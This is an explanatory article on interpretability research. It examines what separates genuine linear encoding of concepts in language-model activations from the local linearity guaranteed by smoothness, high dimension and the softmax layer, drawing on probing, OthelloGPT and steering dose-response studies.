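# Criteria that distinguish genuine linear encoding of concepts from mere differentiability

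## Activations, concepts and what a linear claim says

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations, the numbers they compute internally. A concept here is a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language. Where the hypothesis holds, a researcher can detect a concept with a weighted sum of the activations and change it by adding a fixed vector to them. Much interpretability research (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs) assumes the hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that used the phrase up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

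In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the same vector separated every male word from its female counterpart. Researchers have since found similar vectors for many concepts in much larger models. This evidence is hard to weigh because a neural network is a differentiable function, or close to one, and every differentiable function is approximately linear close to any given point. A vector that has the right effect near one activation is therefore weak evidence that the network encodes the concept linearly. A claim of linear encoding has content only if it could be false of some network, and whether it could be depends on exactly what is claimed.

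### From a film review to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has several thousand entries. Later layers work only from these lists, so anything in a review that affects the model's next word must be represented in them.

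Sentiment is a convenient first concept. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote short reviews from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling the gaps with two positive words (incredible, enjoyed) or two negative ones (horrible, hated). These words determine each review's label independently of the network's activations. They recorded h at the adjective and looked for a sentiment direction in several ways, two of which are very common in this field.

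One method is the mean difference, which is the average of h over the positive reviews minus its average over the negative ones. The other is a probe, a linear function w·h + b that multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the score separates positive reviews from negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early, small language model, the two methods gave almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99 between them, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle.

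Directions can also be used for steering, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) define in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* as moving an activation h along a direction d with strength m, so that h becomes h + m·d, to make a concept more likely to appear in the output. Tigges and colleagues gave the model the start of an enthusiastic review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations grew steadily more hostile and stayed mostly coherent. The researchers were still wary of the method, because a large push can produce an activation that no real text would produce.

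In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) apply the same recipe to ordinary text and current models. They use 2,000 Yelp reviews and three models from different families, reading h at the last token of each review.

### Three claims under one name

Suppose someone reports that one of these models "linearly represents" sentiment. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that people have used this phrase for several different claims, which place the concept in different mathematical objects. Three of these claims matter most here.

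**A constant shift.** Take two texts that differ only in the concept, with activations h₁ and h₀. The claim is that

h₁ − h₀ ≈ v,

with the same v for every such pair. This is the king-and-queen claim. The mean difference estimates v, but computing it does not test the claim, because any two groups of activations have a difference of means, however wildly the individual pairs disagree.

**A linear readout.** There are weights w and a constant b such that

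w·h + b

gives the value of the concept, or at least falls on the correct side of zero. This is what a successful probe shows.

**A sum of concept vectors.** The whole activation breaks up as

h = c + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where c is a constant, each W is the vector of one concept and each x records how strongly that concept is present. This is a far more ambitious claim, since it is about everything in h at once. It comes from Anthropic's work on toy models of superposition, the storage of more concepts than the activation has dimensions. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later admitted that the original wording ran two ideas together: that each concept occupies a single dimension, and that concepts add when they occur together and lengthen when they intensify. He thinks the adding and lengthening matter more. A concept that needs a plane instead of a line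 could still be one term in such a sum.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use a slightly different set of claims. They list the constant shift and the readout, and add an intervention claim, that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. They note that it is not clear in advance how such notions relate, and they connect theirs only by adopting a special inner product.

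Without extra assumptions, the constant shift, the readout and the sum do not imply one another. Small made-up examples can show most of this.

If two negative reviews have activations at 0 and 2 on a line, and their positive partners are at 1 and 3, the shift from negative to positive is exactly +1 in both pairs. But no threshold separates the two classes, so there is no linear readout along this line.

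Conversely, a linear readout can work even when the pairs share no common shift. In a plane, for example, one negative review might move by (1, 5) when it turns positive, and another by (1, −5). If all the negative reviews start with first coordinate 0, the weights (1, 0) read sentiment without error. But adding the average shift, (1, 0), takes neither review to its positive partner. A sentiment readout also doesn't constrain how h represents everything else, so it cannot establish that h is a sum.

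The sum comes closest to implying the other two. If h is a sum and only x₁ changes, by a fixed amount, then h moves by a fixed multiple of W₁, which is a constant shift. But swapping "incredible" for "horrible" changes more than sentiment, so the other terms may change as well.

The vector that a concept adds to the sum is not always the right direction for reading that concept out. Suppose "happy" has the vector (1, 0) and "cat" has the vector (1, 1). Reading happiness along its own vector gives a text about an unhappy cat, at (1, 1), a score of 1, the same as a happy text with no cat in it. The weights (1, −1) work because they give 1 for "happy" and 0 for "cat". The direction that reads happiness is therefore 45 degrees away from the direction that adds it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) build cases in which the two directions are nearly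 at right angles. They also show that the oddity disappears when all the vectors involved have length close to 1.

Suitable weights exist for two concepts in two dimensions, but with superposition they may not exist. Garg and colleagues consider m concepts, of which at most k are present in any one text, and ask how many dimensions d a layer needs if h is exactly a sum. If any kind of decoder may be used to recover the concepts, d of order k·log(m/k) is enough. If every concept must have a linear probe, d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and order k²·log m is enough. For large k, the second requirement (roughly k²) is much larger than the first (roughly k). A layer whose size is between the two can hold its concepts as a perfect sum that some non-linear procedure can decode, even though no set of linear probes can read all of them accurately. *From Data Statistics to Feature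 Geometry* (2026) defines a concept as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it, and in non-linear superposition otherwise.

Yao and colleagues trace the mismatch between shifts and probes to how each behaves under a change of units. Suppose the first entry of every activation is multiplied by ten, and the next layer's weights are adjusted so that the network's output stays the same. The first entry of the shift v then grows tenfold, while the first weight of the probe has to shrink tenfold to give the same score. A computer stores both as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to treat them as the same kind of thing.

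### Why "some features are linear" cannot lose

The claims also differ in how many concepts they cover. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. ("Feature" is the usual word in this literature for a concept the network encodes.) One solid exception would refute the strong version, and there are several candidates, including the circular arrangement that some models use for the days of the week.

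Counterexamples cannot refute the weak version, because it covers only "some" concepts and its defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them. A single good example is enough to make it true. The weak version is also of little use to anyone with a particular concept in mind. Finding a direction for gender that turns "king" into "queen" does not guarantee that there is a direction for gender bias in sentences about nurses. Results may not even hold on a different test set. Lee and colleagues recall that the GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Findings also have to be established again for each new model, because each has its own activation space.

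The strong version can also become impossible to refute if "feature" is left undefined. If the word comes to mean "whatever the network encodes as a direction", then all features are linear by definition. This is why labels fixed in advance should define the concept.

Lee and colleagues repair the hypothesis by making it local. Each claim must specify the model, the layer or other location, the concept, the distribution of inputs, and a measure of error with a tolerance ε. It must also be identified as a claim about *formation* or about *use*. A formation claim is that the concept becomes linearly readable at that location, meaning that there exist W and b for which the average error of W·h + b over the stated inputs is at most ε. If the error is the share of wrong answers, the probe's accuracy must be at least 1 − ε. A use claim is that the model's later computation relies on the representation,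 meaning that a specified intervention on h changes the output as a real change in the concept would have. A successful probe supports only the formation claim, since a network may hold information that it never uses.

A falsifiable claim of this form about sentiment might be that a linear function of the last token's activation at layer 14 of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the right label for at least 95% of Yelp reviews.

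The repair is incomplete. Its formation clause requires only a linear readout, so a constant shift or a sum must be tested separately. Its use clause lets the investigator choose the intervention, and the choice matters a great deal because a very small push measures a first derivative, which any smooth network has regardless of the shape of its representation.

### Othello, and why the labels come first

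Research on the board game Othello illustrates how much the choice of concept matters. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move flips any opposing discs it traps between two of the mover's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, with no information about the board. Probes could still recover the state of the board from its activations, but only non-linear probes were accurate, so the representation appeared to be non-linear.

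In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same eight-layer network with different labels. They labelled each square as empty, "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) or "yours" (a disc of the opponent), rather than empty, black or white. They tested the probes on 1,000 games kept out of training.

| Probe and labels | Accuracy at the earliest point read | Best accuracy |
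|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear; black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear colour probe was at first barely more accurate than always guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game, which scores 61.8%. Much of its later improvement may come from the empty squares, which are the same under both labellings and easy to read linearly. The "mine" and "yours" probe reached 99% by the middle of the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, reports nearly identical figures, with accuracy rising from 90.8% to 99.5%.

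Both results can hold at once. Let s be +1 if a disc is mine, meaning it belongs to the player to move, and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when s·t = +1. To detect black discs, a linear score αs + βt + γ would have to be positive at (s, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two scores in each pair add up to 2γ, so γ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A network that stores s and t along separate directions, but not their product, therefore has a linear code for ownership and a non-linear one for colour, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can easily convert one into the other.

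Nanda and colleagues also added the probe directions to the activations to flip chosen discs, then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. This is evidence that the network both forms a representation of the board and uses it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the board layout from move lists, though this finding bears more on whether the models represent the board than on whether they do so linearly.

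If researchers always respond to a failed probe by searching for better labels, the hypothesis again becomes irrefutable. In this case, the new labels led to a definite prediction that could have failed on unseen games or under the edits. The same kind of linear probe scored at most 37% on an untrained copy of the network.

OthelloGPT is as smooth a function as any other transformer, yet a linear readout of disc colour failed in it. Smoothness alone therefore does not guarantee that every linear claim is true. It remains open which other linear claims could be false of a smooth but non-linear network.

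## What smoothness, dimension and architecture guarantee for free

Every smooth network satisfies one kind of linear claim: at a given activation, some direction makes the concept stronger. This follows from Taylor's theorem. Let c(h) be any number that varies smoothly with the activation h, such as the score a model gives to a positive ending for a review. If the activation moves by a step d, then

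c(h + d) = c(h) + ∇c(h)·d + R, where |R| ≤ ½M‖d‖².

Here ∇c(h) is the gradient (the list of first derivatives of c at h), ‖d‖ is the length of the step, and M is a bound on the curvature (the second derivative of c in any direction) between h and h + d. The error R shrinks faster than the step. With M = 1, the error is at most 0.5 for a step of length 1 and at most 0.005 for a step of length 0.1. A linear approximation to c can therefore be made as accurate as required by staying close enough to h. A small enough step along the gradient also increases c, unless the gradient is zero, as it is where the score peaks.

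A small push is an even weaker test than this suggests, because the vector doesn't have to be the gradient. Any v with v·∇c(h) > 0 raises the concept if the push is small enough, and half of all vectors meet that condition. For nearly all the others, a small push along −v raises it.

The same argument applies to the map from concepts to activations. Write h = E(z, u), where z is the strength of the concept and u is everything else about the text. If E is smooth, then

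E(z + δ, u) ≈ E(z, u) + δ·v,

where v is the derivative of E with respect to z at that point, and the error is again proportional to the square of the step δ. So every smoothly encoded concept also has a shift vector at every point, and nearby texts have nearly the same one. But changing "incredible" to "horrible" is a jump, and Taylor's theorem puts no useful limit on the error of a large jump. A common shift across many such pairs of words is therefore real evidence, in a way that a common response to tiny pushes is not.

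Some early enthusiasts for linearity did not separate these kinds of evidence. The forum post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* listed fifteen pieces of circumstantial evidence, including the success of linear probes, of simple edits, and of averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point. It offered as one possible explanation that large networks' weights change so little during training that a Taylor expansion around the initial weights describes the networks. If that were the whole explanation, part of the list would only show that networks are smooth. A commenter proposed testing the idea directly by computing f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) on real inputs. The post's author replied that the claim was about the features inside a network, and that the map from input to output is clearly non-linear.

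### Three smooth encodings

Two-dimensional examples show how much room smoothness leaves. In each one, Taylor's theorem holds at every point.

As an example of a flat encoding, let the concept c be the first coordinate of the activation, h₁. The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so it exactly predicts the effect of a step of any length from any starting point. This is what people usually mean when they call a concept linear.

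Suppose a concept's value c is the angle of an activation h on the unit circle, so that h = (cos c, sin c). At c = 0 the activation is (1, 0), and a small increase in c moves it in the direction (0, 1). Projecting the activation onto that direction gives sin c instead of c.

| Angle | True value of c (radians) | Reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.5% |
| 30° | 0.524 | 0.500 | 4.5% |
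| 60° | 1.047 | 0.866 | 17% |
| 90° | 1.571 | 1.000 | 36% |

Past 90 degrees the reading falls while the concept continues to rise, so that 150 degrees gives the same reading as 30.

A probe with a fitted slope does much better. Over angles spread evenly from −90 to 90 degrees, the correlation between sin c and c is 0.99, even though the direction in which the activation moves reverses from (1, 0) at −90 degrees to (−1, 0) at 90 degrees. An excellent linear readout therefore does not imply that the activation moves in a constant direction.

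Suppose the context flips the sign of a concept's encoding: c = h₁·h₂, where h₂ is +1 in one kind of text and −1 in another. Within either context, the concept is perfectly linear in h₁ over any distance, but raising h₁ strengthens the concept in the first context and weakens it in the second. The gradient is (h₂, h₁), so if the two contexts are equally common and h₁ averages zero, the average gradient is also zero. Even thorough testing in only one context would show a perfectly linear encoding. The colour of a disc in OthelloGPT has this form because it is the product of ownership and whose turn it is.

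### Claims that go beyond smoothness

The examples suggest asking how the gradient varies across activation space, rather than whether it exists. Suppose c is smooth on a convex region of activation space, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. For any two activations h and h′ in the region, c(h′) − c(h) is the integral of the slope of c along the segment from h to h′. Three claims follow, each more permissive than the last.

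If the gradient is the same vector w everywhere, the slope along the segment from h to h′ is constant, so c(h′) − c(h) = w·(h′ − h). Then c(h) = w·h + b for some constant b, which is an exact linear readout (technically, an affine function).

If the gradient of c always lies along w, though its length and sign may vary, then c = g(w·h) for some function g of a single number. This is because the segment between any two activations with the same value of w·h is perpendicular to w, so c does not change along it. The function g can be nonlinear, as in a logistic probe, which maps w·h + b to a probability between 0 and 1. If g is nonlinear but always increasing, a threshold on w·h still separates high values of the concept from low ones, but equal steps along w can change c by different amounts.

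If the gradients all lie in one k-dimensional subspace, the same reasoning shows that c depends only on k weighted sums of the activation. For the angle on the circle, k = 2. The claim is again trivial when k equals the full dimension d, because every smooth function satisfies it, but it excludes nearly all smooth functions when k is 1 or 2 and the space has several thousand dimensions.

One matrix separates most of these cases. Take the gradient at many activations, multiply each by its own transpose to get a d × d matrix, and average:

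C = average of ∇c(h)∇c(h)ᵀ.

Engineers have used this matrix for years to simplify models with many inputs. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) proves that each eigenvalue of C is the average squared slope of c along the corresponding eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that doesn't affect c. *A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces* (Grey, 2026) shows that the eigenvalues for a set of directions are zero if and only if c stays constant along every segment in those directions that remains inside the region. This requires a continuous gradient, sampling that covers the whole region, and a region without infinitely thin spikes. Under these conditions, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the smallest k for which the claim holds.

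A single non-zero eigenvalue does not reveal whether c is affine, because a gradient that only changes in length produces the same pattern. Constantine and colleagues' own example is exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), which curves upward but varies only along (0.7, 0.3). To detect the bend, compare the squared length of the average gradient with the average squared length of the gradients. The two are equal only if the gradient never changes. For the examples so far, the calculation gives:

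| Encoding and range | Largest eigenvalue, share of total | Squared length of mean gradient ÷ mean squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, any range | 100% | 1.00 |
| exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), square from −1 to 1 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Arc, −10° to 10° | 99% | 0.99 |
| Arc, −90° to 90° | 50% | 0.41 |
| Product h₁·h₂, square from −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.00 |

On the short arc, the curved encoding looks almost exactly like the flat one, by the same Taylor argument. A low-rank C is therefore weak evidence for a claim unless the sample covers the range of activations the claim is about.

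The argument for c = g(w·h) also requires the activations to fill a convex region. Suppose the only activations available in the context flip are on the two lines h₂ = 1 and h₂ = −1, and someone measures only the slope along h₁. That slope is +1 on one line and −1 on the other. Squaring removes the sign, so the matrix shows a single direction, although the same h₁ has opposite meanings on the two lines. The argument fails here because a segment from one line to the other leaves the region. Real activations come from a finite set of texts and needn't fill a convex region either, so a claim about the space between them may partly concern activations that no text ever produces.

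Constantine and colleagues note that if nothing is known about C in advance, estimating it takes at least as many gradients as there are dimensions, and sampling can miss variation confined to a small part of the function's domain. They also observe that if a function depends on only one projection of its input, a single gradient taken anywhere reveals the direction. However, it takes many gradients to establish that the function depends on only one projection.

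The same matrix is also used to steer language models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains a flexible predictor of a concept on activations and extracts concept vectors from the predictor's average gradient outer product (another name for C). The method suits concepts that depend non-linearly on one projection or that need several directions. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes a version that steers with only the top eigenvector. Every such matrix has a top eigenvector, even the one for the half-circle, where the choice is arbitrary. A concept is better supported as a single direction the smaller the remaining eigenvalues are. Because the gradients come from a separately trained predictor, they describe how the labels vary with the activations but don't show what the language model does with those activations.

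*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports that in trained networks, a layer's weight matrix multiplied by its transpose is approximately proportional to the average outer product of the network's gradients with respect to that layer's input. Training appears to concentrate the layer's weights on the directions that affect the output most. Smoothness alone would not produce this relationship, but the relationship concerns the network's whole output and doesn't show that any particular concept has a single direction.

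### An exact linear map for one input

Small errors are one easy way to obtain linearity, but there are others. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden constructs a linear map that reproduces a language model's computation on a given text with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is essentially rounding error. He does this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

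Golden's construction relies on writing each of a transformer's operations as A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. The activation function Swish, for example, is x multiplied by a sigmoid of x. Normalisation divides x by a measure of its spread, and attention takes a weighted sum of vectors, with weights that depend on those vectors. Golden runs the model on a text and freezes the sigmoids, spreads and attention weights at the values they take. With these frozen, the model is linear in x. Its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, then gives one matrix per input token, and these matrices together reproduce the output vector exactly.

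The frozen map differs from the model's derivative. In one dimension, write f(x) = x² as x·x and freeze one factor at x = 3. The resulting linear function, 3x, correctly gives 9 at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. The ordinary tangent at 3 gives 15 there, which is much closer. Similarly, Golden reports that in language models the true Jacobian multiplied by the input comes nowhere near reproducing the output, while the frozen Jacobian reproduces it at that input but not at nearby inputs. He calls this "pointwise" linearity and recomputes the matrices for every text.

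In a network without bias terms built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero, the same matrix applies throughout a whole region of inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) proves that this depends on the shape of the activation function. For a continuous function f, the ratio f(z)/z can stay constant on stretches between isolated points only if f is one straight line through the origin for positive z and another for negative z. Swish does not have this shape. With the usual scaling, its ratio f(z)/z is 0.73 at z = 1 and 0.88 at z = 2, and it changes at every value in between.

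For any function f and any non-zero input x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to f(x). The existence of an exact linear map for one input is therefore not evidence that a model is linear. A claim of global linearity requires a single map, or a single direction, that still works when the text changes.

Golden's matrices may still be useful because they come from the model's actual attention weights and gates. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions in Qwen 3 14B translate into words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Applying a matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" in the middle of other texts also made three models bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. These are pilot results with one example per model, but they are the part of the work that could have failed. Golden adds that accuracy near an input may matter less for language models, because real inputs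 are sequences of words and never take the values in between. That is a fair reply if the aim is to explain one prediction, but it gives no reason to expect the same matrix on the next text.

### More dimensions than texts

A probe can also succeed because activation space has so many dimensions. If three points in a plane are not all on one line, a straight line can separate the black points from the white ones however they are labelled. For four points at the corners of a square, a straight line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It fails on the two in which opposite corners have the same colour and adjacent corners differ. The linear probe for disc colour in Othello failed on this same pattern.

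Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. If N points in d dimensions have no special alignment, the number of labellings that a linear threshold can separate is

2·[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When N is at most d + 1, this equals 2ᴺ, which is every possible labelling. When N is 2(d + 1), it is exactly half of them, and in high dimensions the share drops rapidly once N exceeds that figure.

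An activation of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. A linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts whose activations are in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194 such texts. Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 Yelp reviews, few enough that some probe would fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. At this scale, a probe's accuracy is evidence only when it is measured on texts outside the training set.

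Testing on new texts removes most of the problem, unless something recurs in both the training and test sets. If the same fifty adjectives appear in both sets of reviews, a probe could learn an arbitrary label for each adjective and apply it correctly to new reviews. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to address this. They give every word a random label, use that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. They then subtract the probe's accuracy on the control from its accuracy on the real concept. If both are high, the probe may only have memorised words. The labels must belong to something that recurs. If each text got its own independent random label, any probe would score at chance on new texts, and the control would be uninformative.

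Comparing OthelloGPT with an untrained copy on the same labels tests whether training created the linear code. Control labels differ in that they replace the concept while leaving the network unchanged.

High dimension also makes unrelated directions nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. Near-zero cosines between concept vectors are therefore weak evidence that the model keeps those concepts apart, though they are often taken as a sign of it. Lee and colleagues point out that such findings became much less convincing once researchers noticed that random concepts give similar values. A cosine of 0.2 between two concepts would be more informative, because random vectors would almost never produce it.

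### The last layer is linear by construction

At the very end of a language model, some concepts have a linear readout that is exact and global, for reasons that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. The last vector h passes through the softmax function, which converts scores for all possible next tokens into probabilities. In the form given by Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, the probability of token y is

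P(y) = exp(h·γ_y − A(h)),

where γ_y is a fixed vector belonging to the token and A(h) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two tokens a and b, take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The term A(h) cancels, leaving

log [P(a)/P(b)] = h·(γ_a − γ_b).

The log-odds between two tokens is a linear function of h, with the same direction for every text and however far h moves. It therefore satisfies the strictest of the graded claims, a constant gradient. But this is true of every pair of tokens, including unrelated ones such as "queen" and "asphalt", and it is equally true in a model with random weights. If someone defines gender as the model's preference for "queen" over "king", the linear direction they find for it in the last layer follows from the softmax formula alone.

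The formula doesn't guarantee that different pairs share a direction. Depending on the model, γ_queen − γ_king could easily be far from parallel to γ_woman − γ_man. Linearity also doesn't extend to groups of words. The log-odds of all feminine words against all masculine ones involve logarithms of sums, which generally aren't linear in h. The probability of a single token isn't linear in h either.

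Training may supply some of what the formula leaves open. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask whether the apparent linearity of concepts could be illusory. They study a simplified model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the context and the next token. They prove that if a concept's learned log-odds are the same in every context that leaves the concept undetermined, then its shift vectors are parallel, at least within the subspace that those contexts span. They also show that, in a simplified version of the training problem with fixed context vectors, gradient descent aligns a concept's shift vectors, so that their cosines approach 1.

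In the simulations, linear structure appeared even when the relations between concepts were random, so a shared direction may reflect the training objective more than anything particular about the concept. Unlike the softmax identity, which holds for any weights, parallel shifts depend on assumptions that a real model may not meet. Anyone can test whether a given model has these shifts.

The identity and the theorems of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues find that many papers nonetheless cite such theory to justify linear methods in earlier layers. In the experiments they survey, linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle of the network. One study of six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.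 It also means the results from the middle layers cannot be dismissed as a consequence of the softmax formula.

### When any map is allowed

The claim that a network encodes a concept has no content if the code can take any form. In most models, different texts produce different activations, so a sufficiently flexible decoder can in effect look up which text it has and return any label. Dropping the linearity requirement therefore doesn't solve the problem that linearity is sometimes too easy to find.

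*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that tests that intervene on the network are also vulnerable to this, even though they require its behaviour to change in the right way. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher trains an invertible map from activations to new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, maps back to activations and lets the network finish. The swap succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

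With no restriction on the map, Sutter and colleagues prove, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. They assume that

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is;
- each layer gives different inputs different activations;
- every output remains reachable from every layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Their experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that could not solve the task at all. In one task, a language model is given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable records the order in which the names appear. A flexible non-linear map achieved 100% success on swaps in models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly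 perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training.

A smaller network showed the same contrast. It was trained to judge whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, meaning that the vectors are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear maps, success fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even on an untrained copy of the network. The difference between layers, which had seemed to show where the network holds its variables, disappeared once the maps were powerful enough.

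The result therefore means nothing without some restriction, and linearity is one that networks can fail to meet. Generalisation to new material is another, since the non-linear map for the sentence task failed when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. Linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the network itself solved the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues lean towards a linear reading of the sentence results because the linear maps follow the model's progress, but they say they cannot formally justify that preference.

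## How far a direction works when the encoding is curved

A direction that raises a concept near one activation may stop working, or start to lower the concept, before the activation has moved as far as real texts lie from one another. The range test measures how soon this happens. Take an activation h, a direction v and a number c that measures the concept in the output, and record

g(m) = c(h + m·v)

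as the strength m grows. The first-order prediction is g(0) + m·g′(0). Call the range the largest m up to which the error stays within, say, 10% of the predicted change. Taylor's theorem guarantees that the range is greater than zero whenever g′(0) is not zero, but it does not guarantee any particular size.

The range is therefore hard to interpret without the natural spread, which is how far the activations of the stated inputs differ along v. If v is the difference between two class means, m = 1 moves the mean activation for negative reviews to the mean for positive ones. A range far below 1 would then show only local linearity.

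For the angle on the unit circle, the range is about 0.6. This is more than enough if the texts cover only 10 degrees on either side, but far too short if they cover the whole circle.

### The scale of the output

The result also depends on how c is expressed. Suppose each unit of steering adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of a positive ending:

| Steering strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
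| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The response is linear in log-odds but S-shaped in probability. Extrapolating from the initial slope of the probability curve gives 16% at strength 4, but the actual probability is 98%.

Researchers should fix the output scale in advance and use the same one for every starting point. Otherwise the test is empty, because any response that always rises along a line can be made straight by rescaling the output. Log-odds are a natural choice because the softmax formula makes them linear in the last layer's vector. For the same reason, a straight line obtained by steering that vector is not evidence of linear encoding, so the evidence has to come from earlier layers.

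The probability of a single word is a particularly bad measure of whether a concept is encoded linearly. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified model in which every token's raw score is exactly linear in the steering strength. They prove that most tokens' probabilities still rise, peak and fall. A token gains probability only while its score rises faster than the average rate across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rate increases as the few tokens with the fastest-rising scores gain probability. A drop in the probability of "happiness" under strong steering therefore does not show that joy is encoded non-linearly. In their experiments on real language models, the probabilities of single tokens also rose and fell, while the share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-curve.

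They also show that under very strong steering the output depends on v alone and every log-odds curve flattens, because transformers normalise the activation before computing the output. No direction in a middle layer therefore has unlimited range, and "global" can only mean as far as the natural spread. They prove, again in the simplified model, that steering worsens the prediction of ordinary text in proportion to m² when m is small. The intended effect is proportional to m, so a small enough push always appears to have no side effects.

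### Dose-response curves

Bigelow and colleagues measured dose-response curves, which plot behaviour against steering strength, for five personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including psychopathy and narcissism. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions that ask the model whether it would say a given statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only makes the model agree more often does not make its answers fit the persona more often on average.

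The probability curves were S-shaped, as they would be if the effect on the log-odds were linear. This held for strengths m from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic personas. A formula with log-odds linear in m, plus a term for the number of examples in the prompt, predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. Setting m = 1 adds the full difference between two class means, so these ranges are wider than the natural gap between the classes. This is the best evidence so far that some directions pass the range test.

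The fit has two weaknesses. Bigelow and colleagues restricted it to strengths at which behaviour changes steadily in one direction, a range they could know only from the curves. They also fitted averages over many questions. If behaviour switched abruptly at a different strength for each question, the average would still be a smooth S-shaped curve, so only log-odds curves for single activations can show whether the response is straight.

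At larger strengths, the probability of a persona-matching answer returned to 50%, even after many examples in the prompt. The flattening that Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove would explain this. If the output no longer depends on the question, the model answers "Yes" with some fixed probability q. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so the model matches it with probability q on one half and 1 − q on the other, which averages 50% for any q. The return to 50% therefore probably means that the output no longer depends on the question, not that the model has returned to a neutral persona.

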